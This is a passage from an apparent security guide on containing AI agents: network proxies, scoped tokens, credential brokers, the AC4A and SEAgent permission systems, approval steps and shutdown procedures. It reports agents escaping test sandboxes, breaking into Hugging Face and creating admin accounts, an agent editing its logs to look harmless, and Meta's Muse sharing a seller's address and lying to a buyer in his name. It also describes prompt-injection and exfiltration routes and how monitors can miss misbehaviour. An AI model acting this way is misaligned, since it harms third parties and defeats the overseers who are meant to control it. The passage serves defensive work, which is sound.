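Suppose the developer's assistant is looking for discussions of the login bug. The crawler has probably recorded the address of a month-old forum thread, so the assistant can open it. But if a planted instruction tells the assistant to extend that address with the name of the company that wants to buy her software, the crawler almost certainly hasn't recorded the result. It also hasn't recorded the address of a thread someone started five minutes ago, so the developer may get a warning about a harmless page.

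The check covers only data in the address. The page may still contain false information or a prompt injection, and the agent could still pass on private data through mail or another service. The choice of page can also leak a little information. An attacker who owns two pages that the crawler has seen could use an injection to tell the agent to open one if the developer has a meeting on Friday and the other if she doesn't.

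### One domain, many functions

In 2026, Anthropic described how files could leave Cowork through a site on its allowlist. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API to work, so the API was on the list. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's other files through the API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked the upload's destination and allowed it because the API was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that domain.

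Anthropic fixed this with a second check, which passes requests to its API only if they carry that virtual machine's session token. The failure was in the proxy that Anthropic had written itself. The company noted that the sandbox's established components, which many attackers had tested over the years, worked as intended.

The developer's list has the same weakness. It lets the assistant send text to code.example, where thousands of other people also have projects. A planted instruction could make the assistant post her mail as a comment on a stranger's public project, and the proxy would allow it. Codex's preset list includes the large code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak out.

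A more detailed check can reduce this problem. The web version of Claude Code sends code changes through a proxy that checks the project and branch (a separate line of changes within a project) before adding the real credential. The developer could use a similar proxy to allow changes only to her own projects. But someone has to write and maintain such a check for each service, because a calendar request is structured differently from a code change.

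The proxy also has to read the request, but most web traffic is encrypted. Claude Code's built-in proxy can read the name of the site a program requests, but not the full address or the contents. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to give an approved name and connect to a different site. The rules in the developer's table would require a proxy that decrypts the traffic, which organisations can install. That proxy could also read any passwords and private messages in the traffic, so its owner would have to protect it especially well.

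An allowed site may also fetch other pages on request, as some translation tools and web archives do. If the assistant gives such a site an address, the site contacts that address and returns the page. The assistant can therefore read a page that isn't on the list, even though the proxy handles only a request to an approved site. If the address contains private data, the allowed site also sends that data to the server it contacts.

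### Read-only access depends on other people's websites

By convention, a GET request fetches information and changes nothing. But a website's programmers decide how its server handles each request, and some servers store text or record a vote when they receive a GET. A proxy can limit an agent to GET requests, but it can't make every website follow the convention. If an agent can read any site on the web, some of those sites will probably accept text through a GET.

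Even a site that follows the convention may keep a log of the addresses it receives. OpenAI's agents exposed an access key when their queries ended up in a log that anyone could read. If the forum and the news site both recorded text this way, the developer's assistant could write to all six of its services and would have 6×6 − 6 = 30 cross-service paths instead of 20.

*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only mode that solves part of this problem. The mode allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. It also blocks a more general kind of connection, because the proxy can't inspect the encrypted traffic to check that a program is only reading. These restrictions may stop some harmless programs from working.

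### Shared services as bridges

A shared internal service can also extend an agent's reach. In OpenAI's July tests, the package server gave agents a route to the internet and a place to post messages.

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, quoted in The Stack, considered it entirely unnecessary for the sandboxed agents to have access to this kind of server. Operators can avoid needing one by installing packages before the agent starts, as Codex does in the cloud. But if the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another package, it has to stop or ask for it.

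Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, propose controls within the internal network. Each agent receives its own network identity when it starts and can contact only the services that a policy permits, so every service can identify which agent sent a request. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes the system, and their paper compares its features with those of other products but does not test how well it withstands attacks. An agent with permission to use a package server could still exploit a flaw in that server, though investigators could identify the agent more easily.

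Software on the user's own machine can also give an agent a way around connection limits. Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover MCP tools. It also doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's screen. Docker's *Security model* says that local MCP servers run outside Docker's sandbox, with the permissions of the user's machine. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer.

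Users may also run commands outside the sandbox to get their work done. Several common programming tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic's documentation recommends exempting some of them. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. A company can set Claude Code to exit instead, but the company's developers can still add their own exemptions.

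Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that a boundary has to cover every system that receives or acts on an agent's output. His company's researchers presented seven cases in which restricted coding agents got past their sandboxes through trusted software that ran outside them. Karliner has a commercial interest in the problem, but the package server at OpenAI fits his description. Willison (2026) complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for users to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

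### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Its staff will have to justify giving a test internet access, which they previously granted by default. AISI also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do.

How much this would have helped in July depends on the rules. An agent submitted malicious code through GitHub, which a list of approved domains might well have included because many security tools are there. A rule that let agents download from GitHub but not send anything to it would probably have blocked the submission.

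OpenAI is moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and has added controls between risky workloads and the internet. These controls are meant to stop an agent from reaching the internet or another internal network by taking over a single machine or supporting service. The company is also investing in automated tests in which its own models look for ways through these boundaries.

A second barrier helps most when it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If both run the same software, the same flaw may defeat both. OpenAI's agents combined several unknown flaws in July, so a second barrier would have made the attack harder but might not have stopped it. According to Mint, OpenAI has tightened isolation and restricted internet access for evaluations similar to the one in which a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said it found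 no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials there.

### The cost of tight limits

Limiting an agent's connections restricts some tasks more than others. A coding agent usually needs a few package sites that its operator can list in advance. An agent looking for the cheapest flight or researching an unfamiliar disease needs sites that nobody can predict, and any site it can't reach may have been useful. Anthropic's 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts, not how many tasks were completed, so it doesn't show how often network limits make an agent fail.

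Tight limits can also make an agent more useful, because its operator can let it work unsupervised. The developer's assistant can't work overnight if she has to approve every command. If it could connect only to a short list of destinations and had no access to her other files, she could let it run commands without asking and accept that some jobs will fail.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork found that the software they use to monitor employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

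The strongest argument against tight limits in safety tests is AISI's original reason for open access, which was that real attackers have the internet. A closed test may make a dangerous model look safe if it lacks a tool that an attacker could download.

Evaluators could copy the tools into the test network in advance and build imitation websites with invented maintainers. This takes a lot of work, and a model that notices the imitation may behave differently. AISI is still unsure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so even a test on the live internet may not show what a model would do if it knew the people were real. The maintainer on GitHub was a real person who had not agreed to take part.

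OpenAI reports that its new safeguards have been costly and have delayed its frontier research. A company that skipped such safeguards could train and test its models sooner, but other organisations would bear much of the harm if its agents escaped.

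## Limiting what an agent may do on the services it uses

The developer's proxy lets her assistant send text to code.example. Over that one connection, the assistant could thank someone for a bug report, delete a project or paste her private mail into a public discussion. To allow the first and prevent the others, she has to limit what it may do after it connects. She can choose which accounts and credentials it gets, add software that checks each action, and keep some decisions for herself.

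### An account of its own

The developer could open separate accounts for the assistant instead of lending it hers. She could invite its account to one project on the code host and let it comment there. She could also give it read-only access to her calendar. If something goes wrong, she can close the assistant's account and keep using her own. She can also tell from the service's records which of them did what.

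With a separate mailbox, the assistant can't use the password-reset route described earlier, because none of her 20 other accounts use its address. The mailbox also contains no old mail. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), points out that an agent with access to a credit card account reads all the account's past transactions within seconds, and that the user can't take back what the agent has seen. For The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, the reporter tested two agents with a Gmail account otherwise used only for shopping.

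Separate accounts are less convenient, because reports that arrive in the developer's own mailbox don't reach the assistant unless she forwards them. Separate accounts also mainly protect the operator, as they did in MJ Rathbun's case.

### Tokens for one job

A token can be limited in what operations it allows, which resources it covers, which service accepts it and how long it lasts. For the login-bug errand, the developer would want a token that allows only commenting, covers a single project, works only on the code host and expires after an hour.

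The assistant could only post comments, so it couldn't change the file that makes the code host rebuild her public website. It could comment on only one project, so a planted instruction couldn't make it post her mail on a stranger's project. No other service would accept the token, and it would no longer work if someone found it in a log the next day.

A credential can also last only as long as the agent runs. By default, Benkovich and Valkov's system, Agyn, stops an agent after it has been idle for five minutes and deletes its network identity. The agent's files remain, and the next message starts a new copy with a new identity.

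But the developer can choose only among the tokens that a service offers. If the code host has one scope for all changes to a project, she can't let the agent comment without also letting it change files.

### A broker for credentials

An agent with a command line may find a token in a file or in its environment's settings, and could then leak it. A credential broker is a program outside the agent's reach that keeps the token and adds it to requests on the agent's behalf:

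1. The assistant's request leaves its machine with a placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The broker identifies the assistant and checks the destination and the operation against its rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards it.
4. The broker passes the service's reply back to the assistant, after removing any credential in it.

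An assistant that followed a planted instruction to send out every secret on the machine would then send only a placeholder, which no service accepts. The broker can also hold a long-lived refresh token and exchange it for short-lived tokens, so the assistant can work overnight without holding either kind of token.

Agyn similarly puts each secret only into the container that needs it, usually one that runs an MCP server, and never into the container that runs the agent. A container is a compartment with its own files and processes. Meta says Muse uses stand-ins for credentials, which follows the same principle. According to Techlicious, Meta says Muse doesn't see payment details either. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* adds that Muse pays with a new card number for each purchase, which should make a number stolen from one store of little use elsewhere.

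The assistant can still misuse a token without knowing it. If a forum post persuades the assistant to forward private mail, the broker will attach a valid credential unless a rule forbids that message. The broker is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The broker also covers only the credentials the operator gave it. An agent that finds a key online or registers an account for itself, as agents did in July, can use that credential without going through the broker.

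### Caps on number, spending and rate

The developer might allow ten emails a day, one public post a day, one comment a minute and no spending. The broker or the service has to count these actions, because the model may miscount or ignore the limit.

Limits on an agent should cover the total as well as each action. A limit of $200 per purchase permits ten purchases of $190, for a total of $1,900. Counting separately for each tool leaves a similar gap, since an assistant that has reached a limit of ten emails in its mail tool could send ten more through a browser.

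Agent software doesn't always offer such limits. Agyn, for example, still lacks a hard spending cap, according to Benkovich and Valkov. Even a strict cap limits only the amount of harm, since the assistant could still reveal the developer's confidential meeting in its first email of the day.

### What happens to the 20 paths

Suppose the developer makes the calendar and the code host read-only. The assistant can still read six services but write to only two, so the number of cross-service paths falls from 20 to 10 (6×2 − 2). All ten lead to her mail or her social account, where the assistant can reach strangers and the public.

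She could make those two read-only instead. The formula again gives ten, but the remaining paths lead to the calendar and the code host, so a leak to strangers is less likely. It is still possible, because anyone can read comments on a public project, and if the assistant adds a stranger to an appointment, the calendar service may email that person an invitation. Each choice also breaks part of the login-bug errand, since the first prevents the comment and the second prevents the emails.

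Narrow tokens can avoid that choice, but the count doesn't reflect them because it treats a service as either writable or not. If the assistant may only comment on one project, it still has 20 paths, though it has lost the hidden route to her website. A more useful rule has to specify which objects on the service the agent may touch and what it may do to them.

### AC4A: the same permissions for APIs and browsers

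In Sharma and Grossman's AC4A system, a permission consists of a set of resources and an action. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar's tree might branch from years to months to days, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers everything in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January.

The application also defines the actions, typically read, write and create. Because create is separate from write, an agent can have permission to add appointments without being able to change or delete existing ones.

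When an agent calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call and checks it in three steps:

1. A function written for the application works out which permissions the call requires. A request for events from 1 January to 15 February might require read access to those 46 days or, if the function is less precise, to all of January and February.
2. AC4A takes the permissions that the user has granted for the same action and subtracts what each covers from what the call requires.
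3. If nothing remains, the call goes through. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user which part is missing.

Suppose the developer has granted the assistant read access to events in June and create access to events for the whole year. If the assistant requests the events for June and July, AC4A subtracts June from the request, leaving July still in need of permission. The create permission doesn't let the assistant read July's events, because AC4A checks each action separately. The developer can then grant read access to July alone.

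For browsers, a configuration file maps parts of a web page to the same resources and actions. On Outlook's calendar page, for example, the grid of events requires read access to the displayed month, and the "New event" button requires create access. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places dark boxes marked with a cross over everything the agent lacks permission for. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

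The two versions can treat omissions differently. If nobody has described an API call, a cautious function can require very broad permissions for it, which in practice blocks the call. If nobody has described part of a web page, the agent can see and use it. This is convenient for headings and logos, but if Microsoft added a panel of upcoming events to Outlook, an agent could read it until someone updated the file. Sharma and Grossman see writing these descriptions and keeping them correct as AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

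AC4A was demonstrated with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the agent could play freely but needed permission to see or delete the records of earlier games. In a more realistic case, it had to find a free date in Outlook, book a flight on Expedia and get card details from a payment wallet. Its calendar permission covered only reading June 2026, so it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user granted permission to create that booking. AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card. The same permissions imposed the same limits whether the agent used APIs or the browser.

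Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on two examples by deliberately triggering requests it should block. They did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under such limits. It is therefore unclear how many permissions someone would have to grant in a normal week, or how often a mistake in a description would let something through.

AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. If the developer grants write access to Friday so that the assistant can move one meeting, the assistant can later delete another Friday meeting. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but someone would have to decide when each one expires. Permissions can also overlap. If she has granted access to October and separately to all of 2026, the assistant can still access October after she removes the October permission, because the 2026 permission covers it.

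### Rules about where information came from

AC4A treats a request to send mail the same way whether the developer's instruction or a stranger's forum post led to it. SEAgent also considers what the agent has read. Ji and colleagues describe SEAgent as mandatory access control, meaning that central rules apply to every agent and tool, and an agent can't relax them for itself.

SEAgent gives each tool five labels. Three cover where the tool acts (the local machine, an outside service or a physical device), what it does (read, write or execute) and how serious its effects could be. The other two cover whether its results are personal and whether they come from a trusted source. Before each new tool call, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths in its record of how information has moved.

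One rule in the researchers' tests blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. An action that matches no rule goes ahead, whereas AC4A blocks an API call unless a permission covers it.

The first of these rules would probably stop the login-bug errand, because the assistant reads a public forum before it sends mail. The developer could set SEAgent to prompt her for approval instead of blocking the errand, but she would then get a prompt every time she wanted a similar errand done.

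On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 39.14% of the time, against an older defence called IsolateGPT 0.82% of the time, and against SEAgent never. To find out what this protection costs, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. They ran it once with each conversation condensed into a single request, and once with the earlier conversation stored in SEAgent's memory component. The figures are the share of tool calls that were correct:

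| Tools in the task | Single request, no protection | Single request, SEAgent | Full conversation, no protection | Full conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Ji and colleagues call the overall drop with full conversations, from 73.0% to 68.3%, modest. But on tasks with two tools, SEAgent lost about a third of the correct calls. It did better than the unprotected agent on longer tasks, so the need to combine tools doesn't alone explain the loss. The loss still matters because reading with one tool and acting with another is what the developer wants an assistant for.

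SEAgent wrongly flagged only two harmless tasks in the single-request test. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers note that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have avoided these errors. That label would also let an attacker reach the agent through Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

Teams of agents using SEAgent completed slightly more travel and mortgage tasks than a system without it. Those runs used no labels and enforced no rules, so they measure the effect of SEAgent's memory component, not its restrictions.

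### Why the right permissions are hard to know in advance

AC4A and SEAgent enforce rules that someone has to write. For the login-bug errand, the ideal rule would permit one email to each of the four people who reported the bug. But when the developer makes her request, nobody has a list of those people. The assistant has to find them in bug reports and a forum thread, so the rule would depend on text that strangers wrote, and a stranger could get onto the list by filing a report.

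Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context between tasks and working out its permissions again from the user's new request. This is secure, but the agent forgets what it learned. If it keeps its context instead, text written by strangers may influence which new permissions it gets.

Some systems use a model to propose permissions. In AC4A, the user chooses what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the missing permission or look for a way to do without it. A model can also draft the permission for the user to approve, or grant it without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman warn that letting the model grant permissions offers no security beyond a record of what happened, because a prompt injection could influence the model.

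Conseca gives its policy-writing model only trusted information, such as the user's request, and ordinary code then enforces the policy. Forum posts therefore can't influence the policy, but the model also wouldn't have the four email addresses, so it would have to write something broader, such as permission to email anyone who had reported the bug.

Rules are also hard to write for an agent whose only actions are clicks and keystrokes. A click at a given point on the screen might open a message or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a system called ceLLMate therefore checks the web requests that the clicks produce, but it needs the website's developers to describe what those requests mean.

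Finally, the available permissions may be much broader than the task. On a Mac, a program can ask for "Full Disk Access". The magazine columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, although he had not given it that access. According to the Los Angeles Times, Meta's spokesperson replied that users have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector, which Aten says he didn't do. Either way, a user who wants an agent to watch for one kind of message shouldn't have to give it access to the whole disk. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this.

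### Actions that need a person's approval

By the time the assistant has written its four emails, the recipients and the text are known, and the developer can judge them in a way that no rule written beforehand could. But each question takes some of her attention, so she should save her approval for actions that are hard to undo, affect other people or extend the assistant's reach:

| Action | Why it needs approval | What the developer should see |
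|---|---|---|
| Public post | Other sites and agents may copy it before she can delete it | The full text and the account it will appear under |
| Payment | She may not get the money back | The seller, the item, the total and whether the charge repeats |
| New account | It adds paths and a credential that she may not know about | The service, the name on the account and its purpose |
| First message to a stranger | It can reveal private facts or commit her to something | The recipient, the full text and any attachments |

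An agent can read information and make small changes to the user's own calendar without asking first, provided the user can reverse the changes and they don't send invitations to anyone.

According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

For posts and emails, showing the developer a draft is better than asking her a yes-or-no question because she can read the exact words and change them. The assistant could show her the comment and all four emails together. This would interrupt her once instead of five times, and she might notice if one email differed from the rest. The software then has to send exactly the text she approved. Otherwise, the assistant could edit a draft after she approved it and send something she had never read.

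Drafts work as a safeguard only if the assistant can't send them itself. If a mail service has one permission scope for both drafting and sending, the drafts have to stay in the harness until the user approves them. Waiting for approval also causes delays. An announcement written at two in the morning can wait until the user wakes up, but a buyer on a marketplace may go elsewhere. The safeguard also depends on someone being willing to read the drafts. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would probably have approved drafts unread or turned off the approval step.

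Even people willing to read each permission request get tired of them, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Suppose the developer's assistant makes 40 requests a day and one harmful request turns up every ten days, so she has to spot one among 400. If she could remove 84% of the harmless requests, the rate Anthropic got from sandboxing, about 64 requests would remain, and the harmful one would be easier to spot.

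Users can also reduce the number of prompts by permanently allowing a pattern when SEAgent flags a suspicious path. SEAgent then adds a rule for that exact flow of information and gives it priority over the others. If the developer chose this during a harmless errand that used forum content in an email, content from a post planted next month might reach an email the same way without a prompt.

### The keyboard that Muse sold

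Matt Robb, the Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. During setup, Muse asked him for either one-time or permanent permission to send automatic messages to interested buyers. He chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's Czech article on the case, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered.

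Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, sent the buyer the address and arranged an evening pickup. When the buyer arrived and Robb didn't appear, Muse told him, "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer sent a photo of the entrance, waited, and left without the keyboard. Muse apologised to him in Robb's name with an invented excuse, and only then told Robb what had happened. Mint reported the price as $600, but The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* put it at CA$15, which fits better with Robb's complaint that Muse had agreed to a lowball offer.

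They also differ on how Muse came to share the address. If the template contained it, as SMARTmania reports, permission to send the template covered the address too. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column based on the Guardian's reporting, gives Muse's own explanation, which is that Robb had entered the address as a pickup point and separately approved automatic replies, and Muse wrongly took the two together as permission to share it. A model's account of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence, but this one describes a real risk, since two permissions that each seem harmless can together allow something the user never considered.

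Muse surprised Robb even though Meta found that it broke no privacy rules, because a permission to send messages covers anything a message can contain. In this sale, Muse used messages to negotiate a price, disclose an address and make a false claim about where Robb was. It was supposed to ask before spending his money, but it could commit him to a sale under a standing permission to send messages.

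Separate operations would have allowed different rules for these steps. Muse could answer questions about the keyboard freely but would have to use a separate tool to accept an offer, with the item and price as arguments. Software could then ask Robb, or at least compare the price with his minimum. For another item, according to the Los Angeles Times, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. A check on the tool wouldn't catch a price mentioned in an ordinary message, so the buyer might still expect the discount, but Muse couldn't complete the sale at that price.

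The software could handle the address the way a credential broker handles a credential. Muse would write a placeholder, and the software would replace it with the real address only after Robb approved the sale. Without that approval, the buyer would not have known where to go.

After the incident, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it. According to Politis, Muse gave the address to five more people. The instruction depended on the model following it. Deleting the address from the template and from Muse's stored information would have left Muse with no address to send. Robb also proposed that Facebook label automatic replies "Sent By Muse", because the buyer could not reliably tell that he was talking to software. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

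## Stopping an agent and repairing the effects across services

After Robb disconnected Muse from his apps, the people who had received his address still had it. Stopping an agent prevents its next action, but anything it has already sent, posted or scheduled may be on other companies' computers.

Suppose the developer checks her sent mail on Monday and finds that her assistant spent the weekend emailing strangers about her software. It also opened an account on a programming wiki and filled several pages with notes. She ends the run at once.

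### What outlasts the model

At nine o'clock the Gateway runs the model again to produce the daily summary of bug reports. If the assistant saved a note to keep contacting strangers, the new run may continue where the old one stopped. A helper agent that the assistant started runs separately, and a hosted routine continues even if the user switches off her laptop. If the assistant scheduled an email for Tuesday, the mail provider's servers will send it without any further request.

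The assistant's access also continues after the run ends. Its tokens work until they expire or a service rejects them, and its browser stays logged in. In July, agents at OpenAI obtained one-year tokens for the company's package server. If staff had only stopped the agents, anyone holding those tokens could have used them until July 2027.

Other agents can use what a stopped agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. The notes on the developer's wiki pages could cause similar trouble if another agent acts on them.

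### An order for shutting down

The developer needs to do more than end the run, and some of it depends on other people:

| Step | What she does | Whose help she may need | What she needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the process | Ends the run, the Gateway and any helper agents | The hosting company, for runs on its servers | A list of everything that can start the model |
| 2. Cut the network | Blocks all of the machine's connections | Whoever manages the network | A switch that the agent can't change |
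| 3. Revoke credentials | Removes tokens, keys and logged-in sessions at each service | The service, for accounts she can't enter | A list of accounts and credentials |
| 4. Cancel scheduled work | Deletes timers, automation rules and unsent messages | Services that hold messages she can't cancel | A list of jobs and where they run |
| 5. List what it wrote | Compares her own log with each service's records | Services whose records she can't see | A log that the agent can't edit |
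| 6. Repair the effects | Deletes or corrects what she can and asks others to do the rest | Site owners, recipients and anyone with a copy | Links, times and contact details |

A user can stop the assistant's process and disconnect its machine from the network in seconds, before she knows what went wrong. Disconnecting the machine also limits what any run she failed to stop can do. She shouldn't wipe the machine yet, because its files may be the only record of what the assistant did. If an email is scheduled to go out in five minutes, she should cancel it before repairing anything else.

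She should revoke access to her mail first, because anyone who controls the mailbox can reset passwords elsewhere. Leaving aside pages that anyone can read, this cuts the assistant's cross-service paths from 20 to 12. Revoking the calendar, the code host and the social account, in that order, cuts them to 6, 2 and 0. If she forgets the social account, the assistant can still carry text from the forum and the news site to her followers. Changing her password may not be enough, since some services leave existing keys and sessions active.

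The wiki account is harder to close because she doesn't have its password. If the assistant registered it with her email address, she can reset the password. Otherwise she has to persuade the wiki's owner that the account belongs to her assistant.

Before restarting the assistant, she should read its standing files and notes, remove anything that caused the problem, and issue new credentials. Restarting too soon is risky. After the outage in early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

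### How long it took OpenAI to stop everything

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked the evaluation from running and cut off outbound network access for the research environment it used.

Finding every copy of the models took longer, even though they were on OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the internal research model and its close relatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and stopped another saved version that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

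The developer has far fewer runs to find, but they may be spread across more companies, so her inventory should include hosted routines and rules on automation services as well as the jobs on her laptop.

### Records that the agent can't change

Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to find out. Degioanni told Live Science that oversight has to rely instead on records that nobody can modify. What a service displays may also be unreliable, since an agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

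The developer's credential broker could keep a better log, on a machine the assistant can't reach. For each request, the broker would record the time, the service, the operation, the credential and the run that made it, along with a link to anything the assistant created. If the broker recorded two comments over the weekend and the code host shows five, the assistant has a way to reach the code host that bypasses the broker.

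OpenAI and Hugging Face had to combine their records to establish what had happened in July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

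Such records may become evidence. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including material on any other accounts or services its agents had used.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. A full copy of every prompt would include the developer's private mail, so she has to protect the log and decide how long to keep it. But deleting too much can make it impossible to warn people, such as the ChatGPT users whose leaked images OpenAI could not match to accounts.

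### Removing and correcting what the agent wrote

The developer could send the wiki's owner the account name, a list of the edited pages and the time of each edit, and offer to help restore the earlier versions. She shouldn't give this job to the assistant, which would need its access back and might make more unwanted edits.

She can't withdraw the emails, but she can write to the recipients, explain that software sent the messages, and ask them to delete any private information. If the assistant published something false about a person, posting a correction at the same web address may do more good than deleting the page, because people who follow old links will find the correction.

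Saving a copy before removing anything makes sense. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had put on the storage platform, then had them removed from public view. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave MJ Rathbun's account up for a similar reason.

Some repairs require a platform's cooperation. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. On the German wiki, volunteers had to delete the pages themselves.

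### Signs that came before the alert

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, so a faster shutdown would have made little difference. The alert came from general security monitoring, as there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

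OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
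| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC concerned unusual requests linked to the server | Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

The first and last of these signs came about eight weeks apart. The agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time of the final alert, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

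These dates suggest that OpenAI's main problem was how it used the information it had. Responders already knew about the message board in June, but the people in charge in July did not understand what it meant. More monitoring would not have fixed that without clearer rules on whom to tell and when to stop.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since connected its monitors, which examine models' reasoning and actions, to a system that pages staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure therefore have to stop the run, whereas in June the run continued.

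If such a rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33. At 14:43, agents gained access to credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, and at 16:48 one created a new administrator account. A pause at 12:33 might have prevented both. However, staff did not link the alert to the evaluation until later, so they might not have known which runs to pause.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the rule gives them another 30 minutes after the page. An agent could therefore have up to an hour to act. That is short compared with the 13 hours in which agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, but long enough to publish hundreds of posts. OpenAI is working on ways to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

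According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested this on an incident it had already studied, and it had used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitors it used to review past runs. Future agents may behave differently, and their reasoning may reveal less about possible misbehaviour. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals about this.

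If most severe alerts turn out to be false alarms, staff may get used to dismissing them, much as users do with permission prompts.

The developer has no on-call team, but she could set her proxy to cut the assistant's network access if it sends more than ten emails in an hour. The connection would stay off until she reviewed the emails. This would have limited the weekend's damage while she slept, though it would sometimes interrupt a legitimate task.

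### Telling the organisations affected

By late July, OpenAI had identified four other services where the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had used people's accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September and later raised the number to more than 100 organisations, counting notices sent through 26 September. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* adds that OpenAI expected to notify more, so the total has probably grown.

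The number of groups alerted rose because OpenAI was searching through old records. The rise doesn't mean that its agents affected dozens of new organisations in a few days. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies are among those notified. On 18 June, an agent researching public healthcare spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service, which holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems for individual claims. Live Science reports that the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it.

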